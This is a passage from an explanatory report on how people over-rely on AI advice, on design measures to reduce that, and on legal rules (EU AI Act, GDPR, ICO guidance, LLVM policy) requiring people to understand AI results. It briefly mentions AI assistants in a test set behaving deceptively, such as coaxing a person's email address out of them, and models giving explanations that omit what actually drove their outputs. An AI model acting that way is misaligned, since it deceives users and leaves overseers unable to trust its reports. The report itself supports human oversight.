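People who read the unchanged advice could have checked its argument against the passage, but they adopted wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. All three changes reduced overreliance. Highlighting worked mainly by making people warier of all advice, reducing adoption of right advice by 14 percentage points and of wrong advice by 18. If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, highlighting would prevent 36 wrong adoptions per 1,000 disagreements, but also 112 right ones.

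Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' own measure, the rate of adopting right advice divided by the rate of adopting wrong advice (from 1.17 to 1.62, p = .04). It is odd that the simplest change did best, and I would not put much weight on this result. The disclaimer did not indicate which advice was wrong, it had no such effect in the jars task, and one result near the significance threshold is not surprising among so many comparisons. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may stop noticing a warning that appears every time.

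The jar task is the clearest case of people becoming more cautious without judging advice better. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. Leaving out the final number cut the share of people who moved at all towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%, and *d′* stayed about the same (0.30 with the number, 0.26 without). Without the number, people had to do some arithmetic to find out what the advice was, and many seem to have decided that it wasn't worth the trouble, as the cost-benefit model would predict. Relative to the time spent on their first answer, this group also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, on average, as the group that saw the advice unchanged.

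None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy on either task, and people in all three groups rated the advice as less helpful. On the law questions, people's confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones.

### Answering first and waiting

Designers use the term "cognitive forcing functions" for measures that make people think before they accept an answer. The term comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses serve the same purpose. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied such measures to AI advice, for example by having people decide for themselves before they saw the advice, or wait for it to appear. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), people overrelied on the AI less than they did with ordinary explanations, but often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.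 People may have judged the advice better or just been more reluctant to accept it, and that summary doesn't establish which.

Later experiments suggest that answering before seeing advice is not enough to catch errors. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment first answered alone, and those then shown unmodified advice still adopted 56% of the wrong advice that disagreed with their first answer. They might have adopted even more without answering first, but the experiment had no group that skipped this step.

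The evidence on waiting is a little better. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered school science questions with a simulated AI and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each question. When trust was above 8, some participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. This raised accuracy and lowered the combined rate of overreliance and needless rejection, so it did more than make people reject advice. When trust was below 5, a message claiming that the AI was thinking delayed its answer by 10 seconds, but this did not help people judge the answer better.

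### Arguments against the AI's answer

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested explanations, which, unlike a pause, give people something to check. They recruited laypeople for the science questions and doctors to diagnose patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, decided again, and then learned the right answer. The doctors' reliance on the AI varied greatly with their trust in it. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

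Whenever their trust rose above 8, people in one group saw one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. GPT-4o had written these reasons without rejecting the answer outright. At these moments of high trust, overreliance fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task and on whether the AI overstated its confidence. The sum of overreliance and needless rejection fell by 19% to 36%, and accuracy rose by 8% to 20%. People's judgement probably improved, because if they had only become more suspicious, needless rejections should have offset much of the benefit.

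Showing the counter-argument every time worked less well. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw one did worse when trust was high than people who never saw one. Readers may learn to skip an objection that accompanies every answer, including the correct ones. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, two-sided arguments seemed to help even though everyone in that group saw them every time. However, those participants judged only eight answers.

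Srinivasan and Thomason then combined counter-arguments when trust was high with supporting arguments when it was low. They used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two groups of 30 people. The figures cover disagreements between the person and the model.

| Level of trust | Measure | No arguments | Arguments matched to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 8 | Wrong answers accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
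| Below 5 | Right answers rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Either | Sum of the two error rates | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Either | Accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row implies that the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points, so by this rough measure discrimination nearly doubled. The model here attempted each question ten times, and a counter-argument could appear only if at least one attempt had reached the other answer. The presence of a counter-argument was therefore a sign that the model was unsure, which was not true of GPT-4o's made-to-order objections.

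The size of these effects is uncertain. The comparison covers only moments when people reported high or low trust, and the arguments may have changed who reported such trust and when. In the experiment on supporting arguments, people also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the pause may have caused part of the effect.

The method would also be hard to use outside an experiment. It requires a measure of how much a person trusts the AI, which these participants reported after every question, just after learning whether the AI had been right. A chatbot user with a legal question isn't told whether the reply is right and is unlikely to rate their trust after each one. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from people's behaviour instead, with poor results.

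### Questions in place of statements

An explanation can also ask the reader to do some of the reasoning. For example, an AI system could ask whether a conclusion follows from its premise instead of stating that it doesn't. Valdemar Danry and colleagues reported in *Don't just tell me, ask me* (2023) that explanations framed as questions made people more accurate at judging logic than explanations that stated causes. Guided hints had a similar advantage for learning in Eleftheriou and colleagues' puzzle. Judging whether an argument is valid is a form of discrimination, but it is not quite the same as noticing that the AI is wrong. A leading question from a mistaken AI might mislead people as effectively as a statement.

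Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of asking people questions during longer tasks. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, people saw a plan by GPT-4o and a draft based on it. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A second had to name the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

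People asked about assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and people asked the what-if question overlooked the most. That difference was significant (p = .008 after correction), but neither group differed significantly from people who got no question, so there is no firm evidence that either question works better than none. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound drafts, which would suggest they were better at telling sound drafts from flawed ones, but these differences could be due to chance.

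A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict even this. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high for people asked about assumptions as for people asked no question. But feedback also appeared more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, whereas in the unadjusted results it was less accurate on them. Both reversals probably occurred because the analysis swapped the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback. If so, the question about assumptions did help compared with no question, but Ghosh and colleagues would have to confirm the swap.

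The two questions also differed in format, not only in the kind of thinking they called for. The question about assumptions came with options that GPT-4o had written for each step, so people were shown possible weaknesses. The what-if question was a fixed template, and people had to find the weakness themselves. The questions did not measurably increase the mental effort people reported. People rated the what-if question as more helpful but caught fewer errors with it, so a designer who relied on user ratings would have picked the less effective question.

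### Judging the parts of a task

If seeing the AI's answer biases people, it might help to give them only part of the problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, divided each question into about nine smaller ones and answered them. It passed the smaller questions it was less than 80% confident about, roughly a fifth of them, to people, and then combined all the answers into a final one. The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the AI's proposed answers to the smaller questions, so the study may not reliably test how people judge without them.

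Another group saw the AI's two most likely answers to the whole question, each with a brief explanation. Xu and colleagues compared both groups with unaided people on 122 questions for which the AI had low confidence in its answers. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant.

| Support | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
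|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likely answers, explained | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Task split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Splitting the task avoided the pattern of overreliance, in which people gain only when the AI is right, but only because it made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong. Showing two answers helped significantly only when the AI was right. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, and they tended to favour whichever answer came first.

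Results for splitting varied widely by type of question, though each type had few questions. On difficult reading comprehension, where people can look up each part separately in the text, majority answers were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% unaided. On graduate-level science, accuracy fell from 50% unaided to 8.3% with splitting. On deception, majorities got nine of 17 cases right unaided and none with splitting. GPT-5-mini had split the deception cases into questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and nobody was asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so people could judge every part correctly and still get the whole case wrong.

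Better support of any kind had limited room to help, because people were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the 952 questions in the full test set. Choosing between human and AI answers according to their confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain the study was far too small to confirm. There was more room for improvement on some kinds of deception. In one set of conversations, people caught assistants coaxing a researcher's email address out of someone, which the AI missed, while the AI caught suspicious links that people missed. A designer could send each kind of case to whichever judge is better at it, but couldn't rely on the AI's confidence to choose, because on the deception tasks the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

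## Can a rule that people must understand AI results be met in name only?

Designers can often choose whether a person or an AI system makes a decision, but in some settings this is set by a law or rule. A comprehension requirement is a law or rule under which a person must understand an AI result, or receive an explanation of it, before anyone uses it or as a condition of its use. These requirements differ considerably in what they require, and an organisation can comply with some of them even if nobody involved understands the result.

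### Four things a rule can demand

Suppose an AI system recommends refusing someone a loan. A rule could demand any of the following:

- The lender supplies an explanation of the refusal.
- The explanation is intelligible, so that its intended reader can follow it.
- A person states that they understand the refusal.
- The person shows that they understand it, for example by finding an error or predicting what would change the decision.

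Only the last of these requires tested understanding. A lender can supply an explanation by attaching forty pages of statistics that the applicant will never read. It can make the explanation intelligible by writing "your income is too low for the amount you asked for". Anyone can follow that sentence, but if the applicant's address led the system to refuse, the sentence doesn't help the applicant understand the refusal. Such a case is plausible, because researchers have found that models' explanations often omit what influenced the models.

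A person can also state that they understand a result when they don't. Some people will sign such a statement without reading, but honest people can also be mistaken. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations raised people's confidence far more than their accuracy, and many of those people would presumably have signed in good faith.

An inspector can confirm from the files that an explanation exists, that it is readable and that someone signed for it, but has to test that person to find out whether they understood. This probably helps explain why so few rules require such a test.

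### The EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU AI Act, a 2024 law, apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for hiring and credit scoring. Four of the Act's articles relate to people's understanding of AI.

| Article | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Organisations take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI | Since February 2025, and in a weaker form since July 2026 |
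| 13 | Providers make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Same dates as Article 13 |
| 86 | Organisations explain certain decisions to the people they affect | On its face, since 2 August 2026 |

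Articles 13 and 14 would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, no organisation has to comply with either article. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

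Article 13 covers what the provider tells the organisation that uses the system. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for such organisations, says the provider's instructions should contain what a lender needs to construct an explanation, which the lender then gives to the applicant. The applicant may therefore get an explanation from someone who knows the system only from its instructions.

The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closest to requiring understanding. Under it, the people who oversee a system must be "enabled" to properly understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But a provider can meet this requirement even if the overseers go on to misunderstand the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the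 necessary competence and training, but it doesn't require anyone to test what they have learned.

How strict Article 14 is in practice will depend on how auditors check compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect audits to fall between two extremes, checklists and direct tests of overseers. With a checklist, an auditor would ask whether the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. In a direct test, the auditor would watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect and override wrong outputs. A checklist is cheap, but an overseer could satisfy every item on it and still approve every error. Langer and colleagues also point out that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation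 can justify it afterwards.

Article 14 has one stricter provision, for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, though the EU or a member state can waive this for policing and border control. The provision requires people to check the result rather than understand it. It is harder to meet in name only, since two people have to be careless instead of one, but the second verification adds little if both trust the system too much.

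Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article entitles the applicant, not the official, to an intelligible explanation.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement is limited to another chapter of the law, so that date has not changed. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that no system legally counts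 as high-risk until December 2027, so it does not have to explain its decisions under Article 86 before then.

Article 4 already applies, but it has become weaker. Organisations originally had to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026 they only have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The EU justified the change by saying that the stricter duty was a burden, especially for small companies. An organisation whose staff attended a course and learned nothing might have been in breach under the old wording, but holding the course may well be enough now.

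### What the EU's highest court requires of an explanation

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The EU has been negotiating amendments, but according to White & Case they were not yet law in August 2026.

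The leading case on this right is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her information showing that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal impossible to understand.

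An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency supplied nothing more, and when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, the city refused, saying the agency had already done its duty. The city thus accepted an explanation that contradicted the decision it was meant to explain. CK went to court again, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" means.

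The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't follow it. For a credit profile, the court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender might say it would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed 2,000 euros less.

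The words "actually applied" rule out one way of complying in name only, because they in effect require a faithful explanation. Even a clear, fluent paragraph that a language model writes afterwards to defend a refusal should not be enough unless it describes what the scoring system did.

But an applicant usually can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought CK should receive the formula, the values the agency had assigned to her, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require this. A list of scores would help a statistician check the explanation but would make it less intelligible to CK. If a company says some of the information is a trade secret or concerns other people, it has to show that information to a court or regulator, which decides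 how much the applicant may see. The court or regulator can then examine what the company did, but only once there is a dispute.

The judgment does not require the company to check whether the person has understood. That seems reasonable, since a lender can hardly test applicants' understanding before refusing them.

### When a human approval counts as automated

This GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, which gives a company a reason to have an employee approve each refusal. The company can then claim that the decision was not solely automated, whether or not the employee thought about it.

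Regulators and courts have tried to close this gap. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulates data protection in the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR. Under its early guidance, as described by the law blog Data Protection Report (2019), decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output. More recently, the ICO gave the example of a hiring manager who rejects candidates with a click because an automated process gave them a low score. The ICO treats this as a solely automated decision, even if the manager reads the successful candidates' applications carefully.

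According to Inside Privacy, another law blog, the ICO's 2026 draft guidance adds that reviewers should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs and limitations. The ICO (2026) also reports evidence that organisations apply human involvement inconsistently.

These rules are based on what reviewers do, so they are harder to satisfy with a signature. But how often a reviewer agrees with the AI is a poor sign of understanding. If an AI system is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and a reviewer who overturns 2% of its decisions at random will agree about as often. To tell the two reviewers apart, the regulator has to know which of the AI's decisions were wrong.

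### Answering for code that an AI wrote

Some open-source software projects have their own rules requiring contributors to understand what they submit. LLVM, a project that builds compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run), lets contributors use any AI tool they like, but they must read and review everything it produces before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about the work during review. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable. Newcomers should start with small changes they can fully understand, and nobody may use AI to fix the easy problems the project reserves for beginners to learn from.

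LLVM's *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* attributes the policy to a growing number of nuisance contributions written with AI during 2025. Patches had become easy to generate, but reviewing one still took an experienced volunteer's time. It's FOSS, a news site, reports that the first proposal borrowed heavily from another project's rules and limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. The later version replaced vague phrases about "owning the contribution" with explicit duties to review the work and be ready to answer questions about it.

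This goes further than a signed statement, because a reviewer can ask why the code handles a particular case the way it does and what would happen if a value were missing. A contributor who only skimmed the code may be unable to answer. In that respect, a volunteer project requires more evidence of understanding than the AI Act does.

The test is informal, though. Reviewers ask whatever occurs to them, and they ask in writing, so a contributor can paste each question into a chatbot and post the reply. LLVM discourages this, saying that passing feedback to an AI doesn't help anyone grow, but a reviewer may not be able to tell. The chatbot's answers may well be good, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies. The project could then end up with a correct patch from a contributor who has learned nothing. This matters because LLVM wants not only working code but also contributors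 who will one day be able to maintain it.

LLVM doesn't treat understanding as the only evidence of quality either. One of its examples of a good contribution includes a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to the compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The policy describes such a proof as a strong signal of correctness, and a reviewer can check it more easily than they could work out from scratch whether the change is correct.

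### Do such duties control AI systems or only legitimise them?

The legal scholars Edwards and Veale raised the main objection before the GDPR began to apply. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they warned that a right to explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", which they describe in *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) as an "illusion of remedy". They compare it to online consent, where people click "agree" to terms they haven't read and companies treat the click as permission. A company could similarly hand out explanations that change nothing and cite them as proof that it treats people fairly.

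Part of their argument was that the GDPR's binding text did not clearly contain a right to explanation, and that companies could claim trade secrecy. The Court of Justice has since weakened both points. It found the right in the binding text and rejected an Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets first. The right is still limited to solely automated decisions.

Edwards and Veale also make an argument that doesn't depend on the wording of any law. Explanation rights belong to individuals, but algorithms often harm people by how they classify groups. If a lender's system refuses too many applicants from one district, each may receive a plausible explanation about income or debts, and nobody who reads only their own explanation will see the pattern. Edwards and Veale therefore put more hope in building better systems from the start, and in regulators and independent organisations with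 the power to examine whole systems.

Green (2022) makes a related case about the officials who oversee AI rather than the people it affects. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examines 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. As a result, he argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

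Green supports the first claim with research on how people use algorithmic advice. It suggests that people often defer to bad advice, and that when they override an algorithm, they don't reliably correct a mistake. Explanations don't solve the problem in the studies he reviews. Much of this research predates current AI systems, and in later experiments some written explanations did help people catch errors. But even in Cohen and colleagues' law-school task, where explanations worked unusually well, people left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. Green's claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee AI, but he is right that a policy shouldn't assume they can.

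Green's second claim is that an agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the decision is wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame the official, who may have had no real chance of noticing the error. Green calls this a false sense of security, and thinks agencies may adopt systems that they would have rejected without the promise of human oversight. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

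Defenders of these duties can reply that Green and his fellow critics judge explanations by the wrong purpose. According to the Court of Justice, the main purpose of the GDPR right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. Doing so requires much less than fully understanding a credit model. An applicant who learns that the lender used an old address can correct it. Even the bad explanation CK received gave her something definite to dispute. She didn't know how the agency had calculated her score, but she could see that a very good credit standing was inconsistent with a refusal over 10 euros a month.

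Explanations and signatures also help establish who is responsible. If a contributor to LLVM is accountable for a patch, the maintainers know whom to ask when it breaks something, even if the contributor did not fully understand it. A person who expects to answer for a decision may also take more care over it.

This reply works better for applicants than for overseers. Applicants know a good deal about their own income and debts, and have a strong reason to check the lender's account of them. But more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, and few people would persist that long over a phone contract. An official who approves refusals is supposed to stop the wrong ones, and an explanation good enough for contesting a decision doesn't show that the official is doing this. Nor does a signature show that the official has the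 time and knowledge to find errors, and it is fair to make them responsible only if they have both.

### An official who approves loan refusals

Suppose a public agency lends people money to insulate their homes. An AI system assesses the applications and writes a clear paragraph of reasons for each refusal. An official must approve every refusal before the agency sends it. The agency wants to be sure its officials understand what they approve.

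The simplest way to meet such a rule is to have officials sign a statement under each refusal saying, "I have read and understood the reasons for this decision." Signing takes a few seconds and leaves a record of who approved what. But the record is the same whether an official checked every file or opened none. Even when officials sign honestly, the signature shows only that they believe they understood the reasons.

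Alternatively, the agency could test its officials by planting errors. Over several months, it would mix 80 prepared refusals into an official's ordinary work, 40 of them sound and 40 wrong. In one of the wrong ones, the applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, but the AI system has treated this as a yearly income and written a smooth paragraph explaining that the applicant couldn't afford the repayments. The table shows invented results for three officials, all of whom have signed every refusal they approved.

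| Official | Wrong refusals sent back (of 40) | Sound refusals sent back (of 40) | Discrimination (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 28 | 6 | 1.56 |
| Bram | 6 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Clara | 28 | 28 | 0 |

Anna and Clara caught the same number of errors, but Clara sent back sound refusals as often as wrong ones, so she can't tell them apart. An agency that planted only errors would have rated Anna and Clara equally and taught its staff to send everything back. If the officials behave the same way on real cases, and 50 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong, Anna will stop 35 of those and Bram 7 or 8. Anna will also send back about 143 sound refusals, which someone will have to look at again.

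The agency needs a fair number of planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate with any precision. Anna caught 28 out of 40, or 70%, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 56% to 84%. If she had caught 7 out of 10, the interval would run from about 42% to 98%.

Planted errors test whether an official notices a wrong refusal. To test whether the official also knows how the system reaches its decisions, the agency can ask them to predict what it would decide if a fact in the application were different. Suppose the AI's paragraph gives an applicant's debts of 9,000 euros as the reason for a refusal. The agency asks the official whether the system would still refuse if the debts were 4,000 euros, then runs the system with that figure and checks the answer. If the refusal was actually based on two late payments, the system will still refuse, and an official who trusted the paragraph will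 be wrong. With 20 such questions, half of which have the answer yes, someone who guesses has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

An official could do well on the what-if questions and badly on the planted errors, or the reverse. One official might predict the system perfectly, knowing that it refuses anyone who moved house within the past year, and never notice that the agency's own rules forbid this. Another might know the rules well enough to catch every breach but have no idea how the system works. The planted errors matter more for stopping wrong refusals, while the what-if questions matter more if the official has to explain refusals to applicants. The what-if questions also resemble the kind of explanation that the Court of Justice thought might be enough for a credit profile.

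Neither test covers every way a refusal can be wrong. The agency can plant wrong figures and broken rules because it knows the right answer in those cases, but it can't plant a wrong prediction that someone won't repay, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Langer and colleagues also point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so testers may not agree on what counts as an error.

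### How people could game the test, and what it costs

The easiest way for an official to cheat is to paste each file into another AI, such as a chatbot, ask it to look for mistakes, and send back whatever it flags. Whether this is cheating depends on what the agency wants. If it only wants fewer wrong refusals, and officials also use the chatbot in their everyday work, the test is a fair measure of how well the official and the chatbot do together. The agency might then ask what the official adds. But if someone has to be able to justify a decision to an applicant or notice a mistake that both AI systems make, the agency has to test officials without AI, at least some of the time. Supervised officials may do better on these tests than in their everyday work because they know someone is watching.

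Officials can also learn what to expect from the test. If every planted error is a misread income, they will soon check incomes and little else. They may recognize prepared files, perhaps because the figures are too round or a document is missing. The agency can reduce both problems by copying real errors that were found on appeal and by changing them often. An agency that designs its own test can also cheat by planting errors that nobody could miss. To prevent this, an outside auditor would have to choose the errors, or at least check how hard they are to spot.

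The test takes up fairly little of an official's time. If an official reviews 6,000 refusals a year and spends ten minutes on each, 80 extra files take about 13 hours, just over 1% more work. Writing believable errors takes longer. At two hours each, 40 of them take 80 hours, which is manageable for an agency with 50 officials but a lot for a lender with one reviewer. Langer and colleagues add that such studies need people trained in experimental methods, that results from one setting may not carry over to another, and that organisations may have to repeat the tests when the system or the staff changes. They suggest combining the two approaches by running a test where a checklist leaves doubt. The agency must also make sure that a prepared refusal never reaches a real applicant.

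The test could be worth running even if the results are bad. If most officials turn out to be like Bram, the agency learns that its human oversight stops few errors, and it can change the explanations, give officials more time or stop using the system. Running the test before the system goes live would provide the kind of evidence that Green wants agencies to produce.

None of the rules described above requires a test like this. The nearest thing in an official document is a suggestion that organisations are free to ignore. It appears in the ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's guidance on auditing AI. The ICO expects organisations to log each case in which a reviewer overrides the AI, record the reasons, and give reviewers manageable workloads. Under "options to consider", *Human review* lists "mystery shopping exercises" that use deliberately misleading information to make sure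 reviewers' input is meaningful. The wording is confusing because it describes supplying the misleading information when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, whereas overreliance is a problem when the reviewer agrees.

Testing reviewers with planted problems is well established outside AI regulation. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether security staff notice them. No comparable test is standard for people who approve AI decisions, though some organisations may run such tests without publishing the results.
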